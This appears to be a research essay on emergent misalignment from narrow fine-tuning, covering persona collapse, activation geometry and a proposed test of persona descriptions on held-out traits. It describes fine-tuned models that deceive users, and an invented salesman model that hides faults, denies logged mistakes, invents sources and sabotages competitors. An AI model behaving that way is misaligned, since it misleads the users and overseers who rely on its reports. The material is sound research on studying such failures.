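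Costa and Vicente tested whether a misaligned model can still play other characters properly. They compared the original, secure-code and insecure-code versions of four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, it rated its agreement with each of 30 moral statements ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

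The insecure-code models chose the ends of the scale much more often. The table shows this for GPT-4o, along with the results of repeating the experiment on a personality questionnaire and a judge's ratings of how coherent the models' ordinary answers were.

| Measure | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: moral ratings of 0 or 5 | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o: personality ratings of 1 or 5 | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
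| GPT-4o: coherence of ordinary answers (0–100) | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B: coherence of ordinary answers (0–100) | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |

The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente defined robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ten ratings for each character and statement. Robustness fell by an average of 75 percent in the insecure-code models, which means the typical spread quadrupled. It fell by 60 percent in the secure-code models, where the spread grew to 2.5 times its original size. Most of the fall in robustness therefore also appears after harmless fine-tuning.

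The models differed more clearly in how far their ratings varied. When repeated ratings varied, they spanned only one point in 67 to 71 percent of cases for the secure-code models, but two points or more in 49 to 74 percent of cases for the insecure-code models. GPT-4o's ratings spanned at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code. A character that strongly agrees with a statement on one attempt and strongly disagrees on the next has no stable opinion about it, but this happened in less than 4 percent of cases even after training on insecure code.

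Costa and Vicente call this "persona-model collapse", meaning that the machinery a model uses to represent and distinguish characters has deteriorated. The name is misleading in one respect, because the characters' average answers moved further apart, with the spread between characters rising by 70 percent on average. But the models also played each character less consistently. If the spread between repeated answers quadrupled, the differences between characters shrank to roughly 40 percent of their former size relative to that spread.

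### Could the damage be more general?

A general loss of ability could also cause extreme and unstable ratings. Costa and Vicente checked for this with 228 MMLU questions and found no statistically detectable loss of accuracy in any of the four insecure-code models. They also gave three versions of GPT-4o shuffled tables that matched letters to numbers and asked for the number next to one letter. All three answered correctly 300 times out of 300, so the insecure-code version could still follow the response format.

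These checks are most convincing for GPT-4o, which also stayed coherent in ordinary answers. But Qwen3-235B's coherence score fell by about half even after training on secure code, so something besides harmful content damaged the model. The models also didn't play a character in either check. If the damage is specific to characters, a model should make more mistakes on MMLU questions when it plays a tour guide than when it answers them as itself.

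The results for a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, support collapse less strongly. Costa and Vicente excluded it from the main comparison because both fine-tuned versions answered most ordinary questions with code. Its robustness fell by about 35 percent after either secure or insecure training.

Other harmful datasets had smaller effects. In two Qwen models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, robustness fell by 38 to 47 percent, compared with 26 percent after training on good medical advice. The spread between characters rose by 4 to 16 percent. These runs used a lower learning rate than the runs on code, which may explain part of the difference.

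Costa and Vicente also tested whether the new answers could come from a malicious character. They had original models play eight toxic personas, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly and raised their ratings for loyalty, authority or purity.

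This is evidence against those eight characters, all of whom openly admire cruelty. A secretive villain might claim to value fairness, just as it might call itself aligned, but it would have no obvious reason to agree more strongly with everything else. The pattern therefore looks more like the model is distinguishing less between statements than like it is hiding its values.

### The participation ratio

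If a model has become worse at telling characters apart, their activations may vary in fewer ways. Costa and Vicente measured this with the participation ratio, a count of dimensions that gives more weight to the directions with more variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Suppose four characters lie at the corners of a square: (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The variance is 1 in each direction, so PR = (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2. Halving the square's height reduces the vertical variance to 0.25 and PR to 1.25² / 1.0625, or about 1.47. If all four characters lie on one line, PR is 1.

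Moving the whole square doesn't change the variances, so the participation ratio (PR) stays at 2. A fine-tune that pushed every character equally toward harmfulness would therefore not change PR. Costa and Vicente regard this as an advantage, because a fall in PR can't come from such a uniform push.

PR can also fall without the model losing anything. If the square keeps its height and becomes twice as wide, the variances are 4 and 1, and PR is 25 / 17, which is also about 1.47. The characters are now easier to tell apart horizontally and just as easy to tell apart vertically. Researchers should report the variances along with PR, so that readers can see whether some shrank or one grew.

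Costa and Vicente gave the three versions of Qwen3-235B one-line descriptions of 1,000 characters and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. In the final layer, PR was 10.5 percent lower than in the original for the insecure-code version and about 3.5 percent lower for the secure-code version. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only about half a percentage point.

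This is weak evidence of damage. Costa and Vicente trained only one model on each dataset, so the difference between the two fine-tuned versions could vary from run to run. They also measured it in the model that became incoherent after harmless training. A similar fall in GPT-4o would be stronger evidence, but researchers outside OpenAI can't see its activations.

### A shift that every role shares

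In 2026, independent researchers posted a study on an online forum that reached the opposite conclusion about dimensions. They computed role vectors for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before and after narrow fine-tuning, using 48 to 200 roles per family. Write δᵣ for the change in the vector of role r, and m for the average of these changes over all n roles. The share of the total movement that m explains is

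n × |m|² / (|δ₁|² + |δ₂|² + … + |δₙ|²).

The average shift explained most of the movement, and no role moved against it. If every role had moved in its own random direction, the average shift would have explained about 1/n of the movement, or roughly 1 percent.

The simplest persona explanation is that fine-tuning changes only who the Assistant is. If so, the model should still play a pirate the same way when a user asks for one. A shift like this fits better with a broad trait dimension or a general change of style, either of which would change every role. But the shift also appeared in a harmless control that stayed aligned, so it may be an ordinary effect of narrow fine-tuning that has nothing to do with harm.

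The researchers therefore measured how much further the Assistant moved than the other roles did. With a as the original Assistant Axis, this excess is

(δ for the Assistant)·a − the median of δᵣ·a over all roles.

A negative value means that the Assistant moved further from its old position than a typical role did. In every family, models with more negative values were also more misaligned. This fits the persona explanation better, since it suggests that the change was specific to the Assistant. But fine-tuning trains the model's default replies, so the Assistant might move furthest under any explanation. Each family also had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful significance test.

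Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but failed in Llama, where the shift pointed in a different direction from the contrast between aligned and misaligned answers. The Qwen result is ambiguous because harmless fine-tuning also produces a shared shift, so steering against the shift may just undo part of the fine-tuning.

After the researchers subtracted the shared shift, a single component explained 17 to 54 percent of the remaining movement, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random data. The movement therefore has at least two dimensions, one in which all the roles move together and another in which they move differently.

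### More dimensions or fewer

The forum study also calculated the participation ratio, which rose in every fine-tuned model, including the harmless controls. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why one found an increase and the other a decrease.

| | Costa and Vicente | Forum study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-235B | Smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families |
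| Characters | 1,000 | 48 to 200 per family |
| Activations | Last token of a one-line prompt | Average over answers that the model wrote in character |
| Layers | All 94, with a clear fall only in the last few | Several depths, with the Assistant's excess measured about 70 percent of the way through |
| Harmless control | Fell in the final layer, by less | Rose |
| Harmful fine-tune | Fell by 10.5 percent in the final layer | Rose |

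The difference in layers may be enough to explain the conflict, because Costa and Vicente found only small, uneven changes in most of the network. The conflict may also arise because the forum study's role vectors come from text that each model wrote itself. If a fine-tuned model's answers vary more between attempts, some of that variation will remain in the averages and spread over many directions, which raises PR. The inconsistency that Costa and Vicente interpret as damage could then look like a richer set of characters.

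*Intrinsic Guardrails* mapped traits such as the Big Five and found that their geometry was highly stable between aligned models and their harmful fine-tunes. Trait vectors from the aligned models could still control misalignment in the fine-tuned ones, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had badly damaged the representations. Removing directions such as the "evil" vector raised misalignment above 40 percent, and amplifying them reduced it to less than 3 percent, the reverse of what one might expect. The study mapped traits rather than characters, so it does not rule out that a model became worse at combining traits into a consistent person while their arrangement stayed the same.

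These studies don't settle whether harmful fine-tuning reduces the number of dimensions, increases it or leaves it unchanged. Researchers could remove the main differences between them by having the original, control and harmful models all process the same fixed set of in-character answers, and by measuring every layer over several training runs. Using identical text would keep the models' inconsistency out of the role vectors. If PR still fell further in the harmful models than in the controls, and variance had shrunk along some dimensions, the case for damage would be much stronger.

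Even then, the damage might accompany the misalignment without causing it. Costa and Vicente propose an experiment to test this. During harmful fine-tuning, researchers would add a second training goal that keeps the model's in-character answers close to the original ones, then test the model on new characters and questions. If the Assistant still became broadly misaligned while the tour guide and the other characters stayed intact, damage could not be the cause. If protecting the characters also prevented the misalignment, damage would be a more plausible cause, although the added goal might also have kept the Assistant from changing.

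## Testing the persona description on held-out behavior and reaching a verdict

Researchers can test whether a persona predicts unmeasured behavior by describing the character from half of the evidence and using that description to predict the other half. They can then compare the errors with those of simpler predictors.

### Turning a description into numbers

Suppose twelve traits changed after fine-tuning. One researcher keeps all the scores and shows a colleague six traits chosen at random. The colleague writes a short description of what the character wants, when it misbehaves, and what it still does properly. Nobody may edit the description after that.

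Several people can then read the description and estimate how much each held-out trait changed in each situation. They should not see the training data, because a forecaster can do well from the data alone. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI system read fine-tuning datasets and estimated the probability of various failures before any training. On a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, it scored well above chance and beat a simple forecaster that knew how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data.

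Researchers can also measure the held-out traits directly by instructing the original model to play the character. Hunter and colleagues did something similar with single traits and found that the side effects of a system prompt asking for a trait had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the side effects of fine-tuning on that trait.

The simplest measure of error is the average absolute difference,

E = (1/n) × Σ |predicted change − measured change|.

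A rank correlation would not detect errors in the size of the predicted changes. In Hunter's experiment, when human trait correlations predicted a sizable change, the actual change was typically only 63 percent as large.

### The simpler predictors

| Predictor | How it predicts a held-out trait | What follows if it does as well as the persona |
|---|---|---|
| One severity score | From how much the trait changed in other harmful fine-tunes with a similar overall misalignment rate | One trait dimension is enough |
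| Similarity of style | From the change in a model trained on the same style with harmless content | The change may be mostly one of tone |
| Distance from the training data | From how the visible changes shrink as prompts get further from the data | The behavior spreads by similarity |
| Human trait correlations | From how strongly the trait goes with the visible ones in people | General knowledge of personality is enough |

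The severity score can be hard to beat. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behavior appeared in others. The two rates roughly followed a line,

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. To take invented values, let α be −0.5 and β be 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84 percent of medical questions (position 1.0) should then give them to about 54 percent of cooking questions (position 0.1).

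Lines fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues' result shows that harm in a new domain is poor evidence for a character if harm in the training domain already predicts it. It doesn't show that one score predicts many different traits, because "unsafe", which they call a persona, is a single trait. The line also depends on how the models are trained. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three, so researchers should fit the line to models trained in the same way as the one they are testing.

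Hunter and colleagues came close to comparing the theories by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the spillover between traits, giving it a different theory of fine-tuning each time. Under some theories training shifts a persona, and under others it teaches a surface style. The predictions had rank correlations of about 0.21 to 0.35 with the actual results, and no theory clearly improved on giving Claude none. All of them did worse than using each trait's average change after other training (0.58). But Claude saw only the test materials, not the fine-tuned models' behavior, so it could not have described the character a particular model had taken on.

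### Why a vague persona fails

A description such as "a troubled, unpredictable character" fits any result, so no result can count for or against it. Suppose each of six held-out traits can rise, fall or stay the same. Under the vague description, each outcome for a trait has a probability of 1/3. Under a specific description, the predicted outcome has a probability of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each.

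If the specific description is right about five of the six traits, the probability of the results under that description is 0.8⁵ × 0.1, or about 0.033. Under the vague description it is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.0014, so the results favor the specific description by a factor of 24. If the specific description is right about only two traits, the results favor the vague one by a factor of 21. A description can get strong support only if its predictions are specific enough to count against it when they are wrong.

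A specific persona description can become vague if its supporters excuse each failed prediction. Marks and colleagues suggest that some unhumanlike behavior, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, occurs when a model portrays the Assistant but lacks the ability to do it accurately. They compare it to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. This explanation is plausible, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any wrong prediction. They should accept it only if the model also failed at the task before fine-tuning. If the model did the arithmetic correctly before fine-tuning but not afterward, a description that predicted accurate arithmetic was wrong.

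### What distance from the training data explains

Distance should be one of the predictors because Li and colleagues linked it to harmful answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, there was almost no link (an average correlation of −0.07), so the fine-tuning produced it. Costa and Vicente cite this work, including the comparison with evil prompts, as a challenge to the idea of a general switch to an evil persona.

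The result makes the persona account harder to defend, because anyone who proposes a narrower character must now show that it predicts something that distance does not.

But distance predicts single answers less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages. Averaging removes much of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If every group had 20 prompts and the remaining variation were random, a correlation of about −0.72 between averages would correspond to only −0.22 for single prompts, with distance explaining 5 percent of the variance. In the three advice datasets, but not the insecure-code data, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

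Distance also failed to predict harmfulness when questions were reworded without changing their meaning. Across paraphrases, the correlation between the two was −0.23, −0.03 and 0.07 in the three models tested. This doesn't help the persona account much, because a character can't easily explain the large effects of wording either. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, its average harmfulness score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100. Some of that is chance, since each average came from 30 answers, but a character with stable aims should not become far more malicious because of a few meaningless tokens.

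A defender can answer that "act evil" describes the wrong character. The evil prompt gave an average harmfulness score of 50, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the character it produced was more harmful as well as more general. A fairer comparison would prompt the original model to play a programmer who hides flaws from users, then check whether its harmfulness also fades with distance.

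The defender can also argue that characters belong to particular contexts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behavior everywhere, and local personas tied to particular prompts. Training should therefore have widespread effects when it changes the default persona but not when it changes a local one. They trained 120 models on four behaviors, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activation from its default position. Behaviors learned under more distant prompts stayed more confined to those prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

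In an intervention, Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then trained it to be sycophantic under that prompt. The gap in sycophancy between this prompt and others was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. First training the model to match other characters under the playful prompt also narrowed the gap, to between 11 and 14 points, so some of the effect may come from earlier training of any kind.

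This may just be another measure of distance from the training data, because the average activation reflects a prompt's wording and topic as well as the character. Researchers can separate the two by choosing pairs of test prompts that are equally far from the training data, where only one prompt gives the character a reason to misbehave. The model should cause more harm on that prompt if the character explains its behavior, and equal harm on both if distance does.

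### When the tests disagree

A failed test defeats a persona claim if a simpler explanation can now account for the whole cluster. Otherwise, it only limits the claim.

| Result | Effect on the persona claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless control fine-tune shows the same changes | Fatal | Fine-tuning of this sort causes them without harmful content |
| The cluster disappears when the answers are in neutral prose | Fatal | The tone changed, but not the judgments |
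| A simpler predictor does as well on held-out traits | Fatal | The character adds nothing |
| The traits appear only with a certain cue | Limits it to prompts with the cue | The cue may select a character |
| The self-description differs from the one predicted | Limits it to behavior | The other traits may still hold together |
| The character predicts only some groups of traits | Limits it to those groups, after a test on new traits | Dropping the failures afterwards would make any description look good |
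| Another training seed gives a different result | Limits it to one trained model | The dataset doesn't reliably produce the character |
| Removing one direction removes all or part of the cluster | None | A persona and its rivals can both predict it |
| The activations change along one dimension or several | None | As above |

A fatal result means that the evidence doesn't support claiming that the model has a character, though it may still have one. Researchers should check the controls before the held-out predictions, because a biased judge can produce the same pattern as a persona. Once the cluster passes the controls, the held-out predictions should count for more than self-description or geometry, since they test what the persona is meant to explain.

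The verdict should be "persona" if the cluster passes the controls, the persona description beats every simpler predictor by more than chance variation, and the self-description matches a prediction made beforehand. If the persona description beats the simpler predictors but one of the limits in the table applies, the verdict should be "partial persona", with the limit stated. The models that Weckauff and colleagues call inverted-persona could be classed as partial personas at most, unless someone had predicted that they would misdescribe themselves.

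If a simpler predictor does as well as the persona description and its errors are small, researchers should name the simpler explanation instead. If no predictor does much better than assuming no change, or there are too few traits to tell the predictors apart, the verdict is "cluster of unknown cause". The model's owner should then test each important behavior separately, because a name would suggest predictions that nobody has reason to trust.

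### An invented case

In this invented example, a car dealer fine-tunes an open model on 6,000 chats in which the assistant conceals faults in used cars. Every chat begins with the system prompt "You are a sales assistant." Twelve other traits change. Researchers choose six of them at random and find these changes, in percentage points: flattery +34, hidden fees +31, pressure to decide quickly +29, exaggeration of its own abilities +27, unsafe medical advice +5, and refusals of ordinary requests −7.

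They write: "A charming salesman who lies when it helps him and is hard to check. He stays friendly, doesn't want to hurt anyone, and works carefully when he has nothing to gain." They also predict that the model will tell customers it is honest but admit to a fellow salesman that it bends the truth.

The control model learned from equally pushy but honest sales chats. One test removes the sales prompt, and all the others use it.

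| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between traits in repeated answers to one prompt | 0.41, compared with 0.03 in the control |
| Share of the changes that remains in neutral prose | 88% |
| Share of the changes that remains without the sales prompt | 84% |
| Tells customers that it is honest | 92%, compared with 97% in the control |
| Admits to a fellow salesman that it bends the truth | 71%, compared with 4% in the control |
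| Share of the changes that disappears when researchers remove one direction | 65% |
| Dimensions needed to explain 80% of the shift in activations | 2 |
| Average difference between training runs with different seeds | 2.6 points |

The researchers then look at the held-out scores for the other six traits. They measured each trait in situations where misbehaving could benefit the speaker and in situations where it could not. Each cell below gives the change in the first kind of situation, then the change in the second, in percentage points. The severity score has a separate line for each kind of situation, fitted to other harmful fine-tunes. The style column gives the changes in the control model.

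| Held-out trait | Measured | Persona | Severity | Style | Distance | Human correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies a mistake recorded in its log | 38 / 6 | 40 / 5 | 28 / 14 | 5 / 4 | 18 / 16 | 24 / 24 |
| Invents a source | 30 / 8 | 25 / 5 | 24 / 16 | 6 / 5 | 14 / 14 | 20 / 20 |
| Reveals a customer's secret | 22 / 4 | 15 / 5 | 16 / 12 | 2 / 2 | 20 / 18 | 18 / 18 |
| Sabotages a competitor's work | 26 / 2 | 30 / 0 | 20 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 18 |
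| Makes arithmetic errors | 20 / 2 | 15 / 0 | 8 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 16 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Is rude to the user | −4 / −2 | −5 / −5 | 12 / 10 | −5 / −5 | 16 / 14 | 16 / 16 |
| **Average error** | | **3.0** | **9.0** | **11.0** | **12.0** | **13.0** |

Assuming no change would give an average error of 13.7 points, so distance and human correlations barely improve on that. The persona's error of 3.0 is close to the 2.6-point difference between two training runs, so there is little room for a better prediction. The persona also predicts every trait more accurately than the severity score does. If the two predictors were equally good and the traits independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

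Most of the persona's advantage comes from predicting when the model misbehaves. If the researchers had averaged the two situations before comparing, the error would have been 3.7 for the severity score and 2.3 for the persona, and rudeness would have caused most of the severity score's error. If they had also left out rudeness, they could easily have concluded that a single dimension was enough.

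The cluster passes the controls, because the honest sales model barely changed on most of the traits and the neutral rewrite left most of the cluster in place. The self-description matches the prediction. Removing one direction and counting dimensions don't affect the decision. The cluster therefore counts as a persona for this base model and dataset.

### Changing one number

If only 9 percent of the changes, rather than 84 percent, remained without the sales prompt, every other number would stay the same, because the other tests used that prompt.

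The verdict is now "partial persona, limited to the sales prompt". The failure doesn't rule out a persona because, with the prompt in place, the salesman description still predicts lies, sabotage and arithmetic errors that the simpler predictors miss. But the description no longer fits the model in general. If the dealer's accountant uses the model without the sales prompt, it should behave almost normally. The dealer still can't assume that deleting the prompt makes the model safe, since a similar phrase in an ordinary message might trigger the persona again.

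### What to report

Another group can check the verdict if the report includes:

- The original model, the dataset, the training settings and the number of seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with several seeds and found that emergent misalignment was far from universal, so a verdict on one model may not hold for another.
- Every trait measured, including those that did not change, and how the researchers chose which to hold out.
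- The exact persona description and the predicted self-description, with proof that both existed before anyone saw the held-out scores.
- Every predictor's forecasts, with the data and code used to fit them.
- The test prompts, including system prompts, and which situations give the character something to gain.
- The judge's version and instructions, and how well it agrees with people. In Li and colleagues' check of 200 answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was only 0.60.
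- The results of every control, including failed ones.
- Errors for each trait and situation, next to the variation between seeds.
- The model's answers and, if it is safe to release them, its weights.
- The verdict, its limits, and which result would have changed it.
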